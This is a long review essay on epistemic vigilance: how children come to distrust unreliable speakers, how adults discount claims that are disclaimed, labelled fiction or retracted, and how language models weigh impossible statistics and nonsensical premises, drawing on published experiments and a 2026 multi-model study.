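Doebel, Rowell and Koenig (2016) presented 194 children aged three to five with one source whose claims were consistent and another whose claims contradicted each other. Noticing a contradiction requires no knowledge of the subject, but the child has to remember the first claim and compare it with the second. Three-year-olds didn't notice the contradictions. Four-year-olds noticed them when people spoke, but not when the claims came from books read aloud. Five-year-olds noticed them in both cases. In both experiments, children were skeptical of what the inconsistent source told them later. Children with better working memory and better executive function, the skills for controlling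 attention and impulses, were more likely to notice a contradiction.

Earlier experiments, in *Children's Understanding of Logical Inconsistency* (1999), found no such understanding before the age of six, even in children who remembered the claims well. Seeing a speaker whose reliability is in question may help younger children. Of these results, the four-year-olds' trouble with books is the most relevant to written sources that contradict themselves, such as the bixonimania preprints. The children may have given books more authority than people, or may not have considered that a book has an author who can be careless.

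Corriveau and Kurkul (2014), in *Why Does Rain Fall?*, studied a subtler fault, circular explanation. They showed three- and five-year-olds pictures of two women and told them how each woman explained familiar things. One woman's explanations were circular, for example "It rains because water falls from the sky and gets us wet," which is true but doesn't explain why it rains. The other woman said that it rains because clouds fill with water and get too heavy.

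When the explanations averaged 27 words, five-year-olds chose the informative one in 3.5 of 4 cases, while three-year-olds chose at random. When the explanations were shorter than 13 words, three-year-olds also did better than chance, but chose the informative one in only 2.6 of 4 cases. Part of their difficulty with the longer explanations seems to have been remembering them.

Both women then gave equally good explanations of unfamiliar objects. Children of both ages sided somewhat more often with the woman who had explained things properly before, in about 2.6 of 4 cases on average. But when the women gave new objects different names, only the five-year-olds favoured her, and only they could say that she had explained things better. Of the 40 children who had picked the informative explanation at least three times out of four, 58% sided with her on at least six of the eight later questions,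 compared with 16% of the other 25 children.

Oddly, the three-year-olds who heard the long explanations showed no preference between them, yet afterwards preferred to learn from the woman who had given the better ones. The groups had only sixteen or seventeen children, but the later preference appeared again in the second experiment, which makes it harder to dismiss. The design can't show whether this preference was vigilance against a bad source, because the children may have thought more of the better speaker rather than less of the one who gave circular explanations.

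### When children go on believing

In all these experiments, a second speaker offers an alternative. Jaswal, Croft, Setia and Cole (2010) instead tested three-year-olds with a single adult who was always wrong. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Young Children Are Especially Trusting of Things They're Told*, the adult hid a sticker under one of two cups and told the child it was under the other. Children could keep the sticker if they found it. Nine of the sixteen children never found one in eight rounds.

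The nine children neither ignored the adult's statements nor inverted them, though either strategy could have helped them find more stickers without working out what she intended. If a child had ignored her and searched at random, the chance of missing all eight stickers would have been only 1 in 256. Always looking under the other cup would have turned up every sticker after the child caught on.

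Other three-year-olds, who saw the adult silently put an arrow on the empty cup, soon learned to look elsewhere. Jaswal and his colleagues concluded that young children have a specific bias to trust what people tell them. *The pragmatic role of trust in young children's interpretation of unfamiliar signals* suggests instead that the children trusted the adult in both conditions, and that the arrow group did better only because an arrow is open to reinterpretation. A child who finds nothing under the arrow may decide that she has misunderstood it. She can't reinterpret "It's under the yellow cup" in the same way, because she already knows what the words mean.

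A voice may not be necessary for this kind of trust, since three-year-olds also follow a misleading pointed finger for longer than a misleading marker. They may be responding to a person's attempt to tell them something. *Living in a digital ecology* reports that three- and four-year-olds adjusted their trust in robots and voice assistants according to past accuracy, but trusted humans even when the humans had been wrong.

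Mascaro and Sperber (2009) told three- to five-year-olds outright that a speaker was a liar. Only from the age of four did children understand that what the liar said was false, although even three-year-olds preferred the testimony of a kind speaker to that of a mean one. When told instead that the speaker wanted to deceive them, children also began to recognise the lie at around four, and they kept improving over the next two years. In another experiment, three-year-olds failed to reject advice about a hidden sticker from a puppet introduced as the Big Bad Wolf.

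An announced liar is like a paper with a disclaimer that it is made up, in that the warning is explicit and the child doesn't have to infer it from errors. But the task requires the child to treat the liar's statement as false, and a three-year-old who can't do this might still be able to give the statement less weight. The kind-or-mean task suggests that she can, at least when someone else offers a different answer.

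Vigilance also requires knowing when to forgive an error, and two 2009 papers by Nurmsoo and Robinson conflict on whether children do this. In one, 67 children aged three to five tried to identify a hidden toy with a puppet's help. They tended to ignore a puppet that had been wrong despite having all the information it needed, but were more willing to believe one that had been wrong for lack of information and was now well informed. In the other, children watched speakers name objects, and some speakers made errors while blindfolded. The children trusted these speakers no more than those who had made errors with their eyes open.

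Children may be less naive than the blindfold results suggest. A sensible person who can't see an object says so, and someone who confidently calls it a duck has shown poor judgement even if she had a reason for not knowing. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that children in the naming task think about what the speaker could have known.

### Why do children prefer the accurate speaker?

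The simplest explanation is that children avoid anyone who has made a mistake. This fits the three-year-olds in Pasquini and colleagues' study, who rejected a speaker after one error. Hermes and colleagues (2018) cite further support from tasks outside an informant's area of competence, where children avoid an incompetent person but don't prefer an expert to someone neutral. But avoidance alone can't explain why four-year-olds still preferred one of two speakers who had both made mistakes, or why children forgave the badly informed puppet.

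Children may work out what the speaker knows or intends. If so, selective trust would seem to depend on understanding that people can have false beliefs, which children typically grasp at around four. Pasquini and colleagues tested this by showing children a crayon box that held candles and asking what someone who hadn't looked inside would expect to find. The answers didn't predict selective trust once the researchers controlled for age. Eighteen children got every false-belief question wrong and still scored about 7 out of 10 on the trust questions when one speaker had been perfectly accurate. However, other researchers have found a link, and this version of the false-belief task was so hard that even the four-year-olds performed at chance.

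A third possibility is that children pay more attention to the accurate speaker and so remember her words better. To rule this out, Schütte and colleagues (2020), in *Retrospective inferences in selective trust*, had five-year-olds hear two strangers apply the same new word to different objects before learning which stranger named familiar things correctly. The children favoured the reliable speaker's meaning, and more than half of them explained their choice by referring to her reliability. Differences in attention can't account for this, because the children didn't yet know which speaker was reliable when they heard the new word.

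Executive function explains children's failures better than their successes. It predicted which children noticed contradictions and, in the Big Bad Wolf experiments, which children rejected misleading advice when they thought the cue came from a machine. But Sobel and Finiasz doubt that inhibition alone drives selective trust, because the ability to inhibit a response improves greatly in early childhood and they found no matching improvement in how often children accept the better speaker's claims.

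The evidence doesn't favour one mechanism for all ages. Simply avoiding people who make mistakes would explain most of what three-year-olds do in the naming task. By age five, many children judge whether a person is reliable and can explain why.

### Noticing, attributing and withholding

These experiments separate three abilities that a vigilant hearer needs: noticing that something is wrong, attributing the problem to the source, and withholding belief in what the source says.

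Children notice plain errors early in development. The review *Children's selective learning from others* describes an experiment in which an adult looked at familiar objects and gave them the wrong names. Of the 16-month-olds who took part, 94% responded with the right name, as if to correct her. Contradictions and circular explanations are harder to notice, because the child must compare different parts of what the speaker says.

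To attribute an error, a child has to remember who made it, and three-year-olds tend to lose that information. When researchers ask them just to repeat a false statement, they tend to report that the speaker said something true, according to *Epistemology for Beginners* (2015). A child who corrects the statement this way keeps her own beliefs accurate but loses the evidence against the speaker. Four-year-olds are more sensitive to such evidence. *The effect of disagreement on children's source memory performance* reports that they remembered who had said what better when the other person had disagreed with them, while disagreement made no difference to three-year-olds.

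Attribution also involves working out why the speaker was wrong. *Knowing How You Know* lists several possible reasons, including ignorance, deception, a joke and a different dialect. A difference in dialect, such as saying "pop" where the child's family says "soda", doesn't make a speaker less reliable.

A child can manage both steps and still not withhold belief. In the second experiment by Pasquini and colleagues, one speaker had been 75% accurate and the other 25%. Three-year-olds judged the speakers correctly 68% of the time but accepted new names from the better speaker only 51% of the time. Pasquini and colleagues call the correct judgements surprising and say their theory can't explain them, so this gap needs replication. The three-year-olds in the sticker game fail in a similar way, and more clearly, since an empty cup is hard to overlook.

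Withholding belief is harder still when the warning comes after the claim, as it does in a paper that discloses its own unreliability in its Results section, because the child has to reject something she has already accepted. In an experiment by Scofield and Behrend (2008), every four-year-old accepted a new word from a stranger. The stranger then misnamed familiar objects, and a more accurate speaker used the new word for something else. Half the children switched to the second meaning, the proportion expected from guessing. *Knowing How You Know* provides clearer evidence, from children of about two and a half. They learned new words from one speaker and afterwards heard her name familiar objects, correctly or incorrectly. Those who heard mistakes were less likely to stand by the words she had taught them.

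## Do adults discount what a text has disowned?

Adults usually believe a claim much less once they learn that it is false or invented, but some of its influence often remains. Psychologists have argued about the reason since 1990. One view is that people can't understand a statement without first believing it. If so, no disclaimer could prevent that initial belief, even one printed above the claim.

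### Does understanding a statement mean accepting it?

René Descartes thought that a person could understand an idea without accepting or rejecting it, and then judge whether it was true. Baruch Spinoza thought that understanding an idea already involves accepting it, and that rejecting it is a second step. Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, compare the two views to two libraries. Descartes' librarian puts a red tag on fiction and a blue tag on nonfiction, so a book without a tag is one that nobody has read yet. Spinoza's librarian tags only the fiction, so a novel that has just arrived looks like nonfiction. To test which view is right, researchers have to interrupt people before they finish judging an idea.

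In their first experiment, 35 students thought they were learning words of the Hopi language. A screen showed a sentence such as "A twyrin is a doctor" and then, after a pause, the word "true" or "false". On some trials a tone sounded just after that word, and the student had to press a button as fast as she could. Later the students said whether each sentence had been true or false. They could also answer that they had received no information about it or had never seen it.

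| Sentence | Students called it true | Students called it false |
|---|---|---|
| True, no interruption | 55% | 22% |
| True, interrupted | 58% | 17% |
| False, no interruption | 21% | 55% |
| False, interrupted | 33% | 35% |

The interruption made no real difference to how students judged the true sentences, but it made them worse at recognising the false ones, as Spinoza's view predicts. The evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. Each student saw only two interrupted false sentences, and the rise in the share of false sentences called true, from 21% to 33%, narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Students called about a third of the interrupted false sentences true and about a third false, and gave no verdict on the rest, so they did not simply believe what they had no time to reject.

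A second experiment tested whether an early warning helps. Women watched videos of smiling men and learned, either before or after each face, whether the man's happiness was real. Interrupting them cut their recognition of the false smiles from 65% to 35%, whether the warning came before or after the face. This suggests that a disclaimer at the top of a page may work no better than one at the end, but the experiment had only eighteen participants. In a third experiment, students learned facts about an imaginary animal called a glark. Their accuracy in judging a false sentence about glarks fell from 83% to 76% if they had speed-read it ten seconds earlier.

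In *You Can't Not Believe Everything You Read* (1993), Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone asked participants to read two crime reports and propose prison sentences. Red type marked the false statements, which made one crime look worse and the other look milder. Half the participants also had to watch for the digit 5 in a stream of numbers. According to Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?*, these distracted readers proposed an average of 11.15 years when the false statements made the crime look worse and 5.83 years when they made it look milder. The other readers proposed 7.03 and 6.03 years, so people who could concentrate seem to have discounted most of the false material.

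### Guessing, knowledge and plausibility

An answer on a memory test can come from remembering or from guessing, and Gilbert's critics think he mistook one for the other. Suppose readers remember half of the labels and guess "true" 70% of the time when they have forgotten one. They will get 85% of the true statements right and 65% of the false ones. If a distraction cuts their memory for both labels to 30%, accuracy falls by 6 percentage points on the true statements and 14 on the false ones. Distraction would seem to interfere mainly with rejecting falsehoods, even though it weakened memory for both labels equally.

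Gilbert and his colleagues had thought of guessing. They pointed out that their students more often called unfamiliar sentences false than true, and didn't hesitate longer over their mistakes. But someone may guess differently about a sentence she recognises than about one she has never seen. Street and Kingstone (2016), in *Aligning Spinoza with Descartes*, found that distraction produced extra "true" answers only when people had to choose between "true" and "false". The effect disappeared when they could answer "unsure". (The "no information" button in the Hopi experiment wasn't equivalent, since it meant that the screen had never shown a verdict.)

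Nadarevic and Erdfelder (2013) used a statistical model to separate memory from guessing. Their participants read trivia from three people: Hans, who was always right; Paul, who was always wrong; and Fritz, who was right half the time. Participants who knew this in advance later remembered truth and falsity equally well. In 2019 the same researchers repeated the Hopi experiment. As the Psychonomic Society's *How do we decide what's true or false?* explains, the raw answers showed Gilbert's pattern, but according to the model, that pattern came from guessing. Interruption had weakened memory for the "true" labels but not for the "false" ones. Nadarevic and Bell (2024), in *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, again found no difference in memory for the two labels among 208 people.

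The type of statement matters too. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) reproduced Gilbert's result only with statements that tell a reader almost nothing when they are false, such as "a twyrin is a doctor". Learning that someone isn't liberal, by contrast, suggests that she is conservative, and a reader can store that without having to tag the original statement as false.

Readers can also reject a claim quickly if they know the subject. Richter, Schroeder and Woehrmann (2009) found no sign that people automatically believe statements such as "soft soap is edible", which they know to be wrong. Kubsch (2026) writes in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* that readers slow down at claims that contradict what they know, even when their task is to ignore the contradiction. He says this check is automatic, but a confident and fluent text can override readers' willingness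 to act on it.

Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019; full report 2022), in *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, reran the Hopi experiment with plausible and implausible new statements about the real world. People mistook false statements for true ones more often than the reverse when the statements were plausible, and less often when they were implausible. Ford and Nadarevic (2025), in *Revisiting the Plausibility Effect in Remembering Truth and Falsity*, found a similar but smaller effect in 328 people, although the reversal for implausible statements was not statistically reliable on its own.

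Their model attributes the effect mainly to guessing. When people recognised a statement, had forgotten its label, and guessed that it had carried a verdict, they guessed "true" 54% of the time for plausible statements and 29% for implausible ones. Their memory for the labels, as distinct from their guessing, was better when the verdict was surprising, as with the true statement that in France one can marry a dead person.

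So understanding a claim doesn't seem to force readers to believe it, at least not in general. The more practical danger is that they forget the disclaimer and then judge the claim by how plausible it sounds. They would likely reject a claim that the Earth is square but accept one that too much screen time causes sore eyes.

### Labels on stories

Most of these experiments used lists of unconnected sentences. In a connected account, adults discount less well, even with their full attention.

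Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018), in *The Power of the Truth Bias*, turned Gilbert's crime reports into recordings with two voices. Participants knew which speaker was telling the truth and which was reading false statements taken from unrelated cases. They still judged a perpetrator more harshly when the false statements made his crime look worse, whether or not they had a distracting task. In a version with equal numbers of true and false statements, severity ratings averaged 5.7 for one perpetrator and 4.7 for the other. Participants who misremembered more of the false statements as true also showed larger differences in their judgements.

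If participants had discounted the false speaker completely, the two ratings would have been about equal. But nobody heard the same statements presented as true, so the experiments can't show how much of the statements' influence survived. When Pantazi and her colleagues presented the statements one at a time beneath a short summary, each with its own label, the memory bias nearly vanished. They suggest that a list helps people store each statement together with its label, or that a coherent story makes its parts seem truer. *Processing of veracity cues* (2025) also reports that people more often misremember the false-labelled parts of a narrative as true. For a hoax paper, this favours a notice beside each false claim over a single sentence in the Results.

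Labelling a whole story as fiction seems to have even less effect. *The Problem of Evidence (2)*, a post from Cambridge University's English faculty, describes an experiment by Melanie Green and Timothy Brock, published in 2000, in which participants read about the murder of a girl in a shopping mall. Some read it as a short story and others as a newspaper article, and it changed their beliefs by the same amount. The change depended on how absorbed they became. This is somewhat less foolish than it sounds, because one real murder is also weak evidence of how common such murders are, so the newspaper readers had only slightly more reason to change their beliefs.

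*The Influence of Paratext on Narrative Persuasion* (Appel and Maleckar, 2012) added a stronger label, "fake". It introduced a story to 186 people as nonfiction, fiction or fake, and the story was persuasive under all three labels compared with an unrelated story. The fake label had some effect on people who enjoy thinking hard, for whom the gap between nonfiction and fake was wider. The story persuaded more when labelled fiction than when labelled fake, apparently because readers became more absorbed in it.

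A fiction label may even make readers less critical. Chung, Garst and colleagues (2006), in *Fact Versus Fiction Labeling*, gave 392 students a speech and described it as either real or a dramatic creation. Students seemed to examine the speech more critically when they thought it was real, yet it was equally persuasive under both labels.

Readers also pick up factual errors from stories. Elizabeth Marsh and Lisa Fazio (2006) had students read fiction that contained mistakes about the world (a character might say that St Petersburg is the capital of Russia) and then take a general knowledge test. Neither warning the students that stories can contain errors nor making the stories easier to read stopped them from repeating the mistakes. Having them press a key whenever they noticed an error reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. The students could evidently check the facts, but a general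 warning didn't make them keep checking.

Appel and Richter (2007) found that false information in a fictional story influenced readers' beliefs more after two weeks than immediately after reading. A likely reason is that people forget where they read something sooner than they forget what it said.

### After a retraction

In the bixonimania preprints, the confessions come after the claim, so the reader has to revise a belief she may already have formed. Information often keeps affecting people's reasoning after it has been corrected, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In an experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert (1994), people read reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said that the closet was empty. Many readers still used the paint and gas to explain the fire, including readers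 who could recall the correction.

A retraction alone leaves the fire unexplained. Readers relied much less on the paint to explain it when the correction offered another explanation, such as signs of arson. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang (2010) found that it also helps to warn people beforehand, in detail, that retracted information tends to keep influencing them. Combining this warning with an alternative explanation worked better still, but didn't eliminate that influence. By this logic, "this entire paper is made up" is a rather poor correction because, unlike "we invented this disease to test chatbots", it gives no reason why anyone would make up a paper.

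Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that misinformation still had a small average influence after a correction (a correlation of 0.05 in size). Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the misinformation, so adults may be more likely to discount a claim when the text that made it disowns it. Corrections worked less well when the original source was credible or when time had passed before they were made.

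*Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (2020) tested whether a correction spreads a false claim by repeating it to people who have never heard it. Reading only the correction made people believe the claim less than those who had read nothing about it. If they were distracted while reading, the correction neither helped nor did harm.

In everyday research, scientists often cite retracted papers without acknowledging the retraction. Hsiao and Schneider (2021) examined 13,252 passages in biomedical articles that cited a paper after its retraction, and only 5.4% showed any awareness of the retraction. Journals retracted more than 10,000 papers in 2023, a record at the time, according to *Nature*.

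Most of that figure is probably due to authors copying references from other papers or from files they saved years ago, rather than to continued influence. These authors may never see the notice. The dermatologists who cited bixonimania could have made their mistake by reading only the abstract. The citation counts are therefore good evidence that warnings fail to reach people, but much weaker evidence that people ignore the warnings they read.

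### Missed anomalies and borrowed authority

Readers can also look straight at a sign of error and not notice it. Erickson and Mattson (1981) asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Most answered "two", although they knew that Noah built the ark. This effect, called the Moses illusion, depends on the wrong word being close to the right one, since a question about Nixon's ark fools almost nobody. Marsh and Yang (2017) think it makes sense to accept close matches, because ordinary speech is full of slips and a listener who stopped at each one would struggle to get through a conversation. They add that people tolerate blatant errors less. Among the clues in the preprints, Asteria Horizon University could pass for a real university, much as Moses passes for Noah, while the USS Enterprise is a more obvious error, closer to Nixon.

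Irrelevant technical detail can make a weak text more convincing. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg and colleagues (2008) gave people good and bad explanations of psychological findings, with or without an irrelevant sentence about the brain. The bad explanations were circular, like those that five-year-olds learned to distrust in Corriveau and Kurkul's experiments. Adults without neuroscience training could tell good explanations from bad ones, but they found the bad ones much more satisfying with the brain sentence added. Students on a neuroscience course reacted similarly, but experts didn't.

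Kimmo Eriksson (2012) showed 200 people with postgraduate degrees the abstracts of two real papers, and added to one of them a sentence with an equation from an unrelated study. The equation made no sense there, but on average people rated the research as better when it was included. This effect appeared among people with degrees in the humanities and social sciences, but not among those with degrees in mathematics, science or technology.

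In both experiments, the people who fell for the technical material were those who couldn't judge it. They took it as a sign that the author was competent, which often works, because someone who can write down a correct equation usually knows some mathematics. But the sign is easy to fake. A hoaxer can use a few clinical terms to sound medically authoritative to the readers least able to check them.

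### Are people hard to fool?

Hugo Mercier, who co-wrote *Epistemic Vigilance*, thinks that psychologists have exaggerated human gullibility. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues that people err more often by trusting too little than too much.

Mercier starts his case with serious efforts to persuade the public. Political campaigns spend enormous sums, yet Kalla and Broockman (2018) pooled 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising have an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. People who receive advice usually stay closer to their own first estimate than to the adviser's. Mercier also denies that tired or distracted people will believe anything. He thinks recognising a good reason to change one's mind takes effort, so people who can't make the effort mostly keep the beliefs they had. Ruth Mayo's article *Knowledge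 and Distrust May Go a Long Way in the Battle With Disinformation* similarly reviews evidence that people reject information spontaneously and successfully.

Mercier adds that many false beliefs are shallow. In 2016 a rumour spread that a pizzeria in Washington was hiding a child-abuse ring. One man went there with a rifle to free the children. Other people who professed to believe the rumour left the restaurant bad reviews, an unlikely response if they really thought children were imprisoned there.

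This account explains much of the evidence. Gilbert's students knew nothing about twyrins and had nothing to lose by being wrong. Readers accept incidental facts from novels because novelists usually get their geography right, and they answer the Moses question because they understand what the questioner meant. The equation impressed people who couldn't evaluate it, but many of those who could were unimpressed.

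It fits the crime reports less well. Those participants knew which speaker was unreliable, could give the recording their full attention, and should have ignored the false statements when making their judgement. The warehouse readers who recalled the correction but still blamed the paint are also a problem for Mercier. His best reply is probably that such effects are small, and most of them are.

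A small residual effect is different from belief, as studies of repetition show. Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille (2022), in *Is Earth a Perfect Square?*, found that repeating wildly implausible statements made people rate them as slightly truer on a 100-point scale. A participant who moves a few points up that scale doesn't think the Earth is square. Someone who believed it would draw conclusions from it. Defenders of Spinoza's view also use inference as a test of belief, and they think it supports them. According to the philosophy paper *Belief*, claims that people accept while distracted do serve as premises for further inferences.

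*Does mere exposure to ideas encourage belief in them?* (Mikell and Powell, 2022) tested for such inferences directly. Participants read false statements, such as that the Tour de France had taken place every year since 1903, and later judged new statements that would follow from them, such as that the race went on during the world wars. One group was told that the first statements were facts. The other thought it was taking a quiz in which some statements were false. The quiz group drew the inference too, but the effect was only about a third as large (0.17 against 0.53 in the statistical model) and so uncertain that the true effect could have been close to zero. A second experiment found a larger and clearer effect of 0.38. Familiarity alone can't explain this, because participants also became less willing to accept true statements that the false ones contradicted. However, they knew only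 that some of the statements were false, so the experiments don't show how much of the effect would remain if a text had said plainly which ones were made up.

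## Do models use signs of fabrication in the text they are reading?

Language models can often find signs of fabrication when asked to look for them, but they use those signs much less when doing another task with the text. The newest models do better, at least when the flaw is in the problem they have to solve.

### Four sources and an impossible number

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) reports the largest experiment on this question, with six models and more than a million trials. In each trial, a model read a workplace chat in which four sources estimated the same number, then gave its own estimate. In one chat, the number was the share of customers that a company keeps, and the sources were a senior partner and an analyst at an investment firm, a bank, and an executive at one of the company's customers. The other chats were about the return on an advertising campaign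 and the prevalence of a disease in a county.

Pradhan and Goley varied how the analyst supported her estimate. In one version she gave only a number. In others she described a suitable method (18 months of sales records on 2,400 accounts) without statistics, with statistics, or with impossible statistics. In another she used technical language to describe a method that didn't fit the task.

In the customer chat, the impossible version says that the company keeps 49% of its customers, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.97% to 49.03%. A sample of 2,400 accounts gives a margin of about 2 percentage points either way, and a margin of 0.03 would take more than ten million accounts. The marketing analyst compares 14 regions and reports a p-value of 0.00003. But there are only 3,432 ways to split 14 regions into two groups of seven, so the smallest p-value her test can produce is 1/3,432, or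 about 0.0003. In the disease chat, an epidemiologist reports a correlation of 0.97 between her model and the data, although measurements this noisy shouldn't correlate above about 0.75. (The last one is really implausible rather than impossible, since published correlations go up to 0.87.)

Pradhan and Goley measure the analyst's influence with a Source Preference Index, in which the focal claim is the analyst's and the consensus is the average of the other sources:

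index = (estimate − consensus) / (focal claim − consensus)

Suppose the consensus is 82%, the analyst claims 49% and the model answers 54%. The index is (54 − 82) / (49 − 82) = −28 / −33, or about 0.85, so the model's answer has moved 85% of the way from the consensus to the analyst's figure. The index is 0 when the answer matches the consensus and 1 when it matches the analyst's figure.

### How much the impossible numbers counted

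When the analyst disagreed with the other three, describing a suitable method was enough to move the models' estimates most of the way toward hers. Adding valid statistics moved them further, and adding impossible statistics had about 74% as much additional effect. When Pradhan and Goley asked the models which source they would rely on most, instead of asking for a number, the models chose the analyst with the impossible statistics in 76% to 100% of cases.

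The 74% is an average over three rather different results. Pradhan and Goley also calculated the analyst's share of all four sources' influence, where 25% would mean that the model weighted everyone equally. These are the averages over the six models:

| What the analyst offered | Customers | Marketing | Disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bare number | 23% | 39% | 37% |
| A method that didn't fit the task | 29–31% | 37–41% | 47–50% |
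| A suitable method, no statistics | 42% | 64% | 65% |
| A suitable method, valid statistics | 60% | 77% | 74% |
| A suitable method, impossible statistics | 47% | 79% | 79% |

In the customer chat, the impossible interval added less than a third as much influence as a valid one. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 gave it almost no weight. In the other two chats, the models gave impossible statistics slightly more weight than valid ones. We would expect this from a reader who doesn't see the flaw, because a correlation of 0.97 looks better than one of 0.71.

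Giving the impossible numbers no credit is still lenient, because an analyst who reports such an interval has made a mistake or made something up, and either is a reason to trust her less than if she had reported no statistics. Still, a sensible reader needn't ignore her altogether. The interval might be a typing error, and the alternatives to her 2,400 accounts are only a partner's impression, a bank's figure and a second-hand remark.

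The models mostly discounted methods that were category errors for the task, like the letters on the skin-type scale in the bixonimania preprints. An analyst who used such a method had only slightly more influence than one who gave just a number. The exception was OLMo 3.1, which called this analyst the most credible source in 78% of cases when she added some statistics. Technical language that doesn't belong also impresses adults without the relevant training, so most of the models did rather well on this cue.

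### Did the models notice the flaws?

Pradhan and Goley argue that models can detect impossible statistics but don't use this ability when they combine sources. To test detection, they showed each model the analyst's message by itself, told the model it was a statistical reviewer and asked it to look for problems. Another model then judged whether the review identified the actual flaw.

All six models found the impossible confidence interval at least 95% of the time. Five found the implausible correlation at least 75% of the time, but GPT-5.4 found it only 20% of the time. No model found the impossible p-value more than 23% of the time, and two never found it.

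The argument doesn't hold for marketing because the models mostly couldn't detect the flaw there. In the customer chat, they could detect it and partly used it. The disease chat is the best evidence for the argument, because five models usually found the flaw in isolation but still gave the number full credit in the chat.

Even there I would want two more comparisons before accepting it.

All six models also criticised every valid claim, and a reviewer who lists every conceivable problem will often list the right one. Pradhan and Goley partly address this by counting only reviews that named the specific flaw, but they don't report how often the models made the same complaint about the valid correlation of 0.71. The two prompts also set different tasks, since one asks for criticism and the other for an estimate. Asking for an estimate from the analyst's message alone would show whether the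 other sources make any difference.

Five of the models show their reasoning before they answer. In the customer chat, Opus 4.5 questioned the impossible interval in 15% of cases, Haiku 4.5 in 24% and Sonnet 4.5 in 29%. When they questioned it, they still endorsed the analyst 65%, 77% and 48% of the time, respectively. In one case Sonnet 4.5 wrote that "something seems off" about the interval around 49%, then gave the analyst significant weight and settled on 52% to 55%. In the marketing chat, no model questioned the p-value in more than about 5% of cases, and the models that questioned it endorsed the analyst at least 84% of the time.

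Cases like Sonnet's are fairly rare. For Opus 4.5, they make up about 10% of the customer chats (0.15 × 0.65), while in 85% the reasoning never questions the interval. Models seem to fail mostly because they don't check the numbers, and less often because they check and then ignore the result. These figures are rough because the automated judge and a human agreed only moderately on what counts as questioning.

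### What happens inside the model

Pradhan and Goley also looked for the gap inside two open models, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1. They used probes, simple classifiers that predict a property of the text from the numbers a model computes while reading it. If a probe trained on the customer chats also works on the disease chats, the model probably represents that property in a general way. A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

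Probes for whether the method suited the task transferred well between topics, with average scores of 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo. Probes for whether the statistics were valid scored only 0.52 and 0.56. When the models read the analyst's message alone, the validity probes scored 0.87 and 0.88. Pradhan and Goley conclude that models suppress the validity signal when they combine sources.

That conclusion seems too strong. A probe counts as successful in the scores for isolated messages even if it gets every answer backwards, as the probes trained on the disease messages did on the other two topics. This could happen if the probes were picking up something like the number of decimal places. And a probe that Pradhan and Goley trained and tested only on full customer chats could tell OLMo's valid and impossible intervals apart almost perfectly (0.995), so the difference was still detectable.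 The models seem to lack a general signal that a number can't be right.

A probe shows what information a model contains but not whether the model uses it. To find out, Pradhan and Goley used causal tracing, mostly on Qwen. They added noise to the words that described the analyst's method and statistics, which changed the model's estimate. Then they restored the model's original internal values one layer at a time to see which layers brought back the original estimate. The analyst's words mattered most until around layer 50 of 64, after which the position where the model writes its answer mattered most. The curves for valid and impossible statistics were nearly identical, which suggests that Qwen processes both the same way. A related analysis found no component that counteracted the impossible numbers.

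Pradhan and Goley made Qwen answer immediately, so the tracing covers only what happens before the model starts to reason. But letting models reason first didn't make them noticeably better at telling valid statistics from impossible ones.

Pradhan and Goley suspect that training is the cause. Published statistics are almost always consistent, so a model that learns to predict published text gains little by checking them. They didn't test this directly, but it fits their results from four successive training stages of OLMo, where the gap in influence between suitable and unsuitable methods grew from 0.44 to 0.61 on the index, while the gap between valid and impossible statistics grew only from 0.02 to 0.06.

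### Asking models to check

Telling the models to think critically made almost no difference. Telling them to check that each source's statistics were consistent reduced the influence of impossible statistics, but also that of valid ones, in all six models. The strongest prompt was a checklist of the kinds of error that Pradhan and Goley had planted. The table shows the analyst's index with and without the checklist.

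| Model | Valid, no prompt | Impossible, no prompt | Valid, checklist | Impossible, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.26 |

Pradhan and Goley call this blanket skepticism, and in Opus and Sonnet a sound analyst did lose much of her influence. But the gap between valid and impossible statistics grew in every model, from 0.01 to 0.22 in Opus, so the models also became more discerning. The more serious limitation is that whoever writes such a checklist has to know which errors to expect.

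### Nonsense in the question

Models recognise most category errors when these appear without context. *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts* (Olsen and Padó, 2026) asked two small models and 16 people to rate odd sentences such as "Every pie knows Eva." The models rated the sentences as more nonsensical than the people did, possibly because the people had also been reading stories in which such sentences made sense.

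Models have more trouble detecting an impossible statement when the wrong word suits the topic. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) compared the probabilities that models assign to impossible and merely unlikely sentences. When the impossible word was related to the rest of the sentence, as when a brake gives a car a parking ticket, models gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time. People make a similar mistake when they accept Moses in place of Noah in a question about the ark.

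A question can also rest on a nonsensical premise. Arena, a company that ranks AI models, describes a benchmark called BullshitBench, with 100 questions that combine real technical terms in meaningless ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected 91% of them, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro 48% each, and GPT-4o-mini 2%. Models often did worse when allowed to reason for longer. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every company accepted at least half of such questions until late 2025. But Arena doesn't describe a matching set of sensible questions, so a model could also score well by doubting every question.

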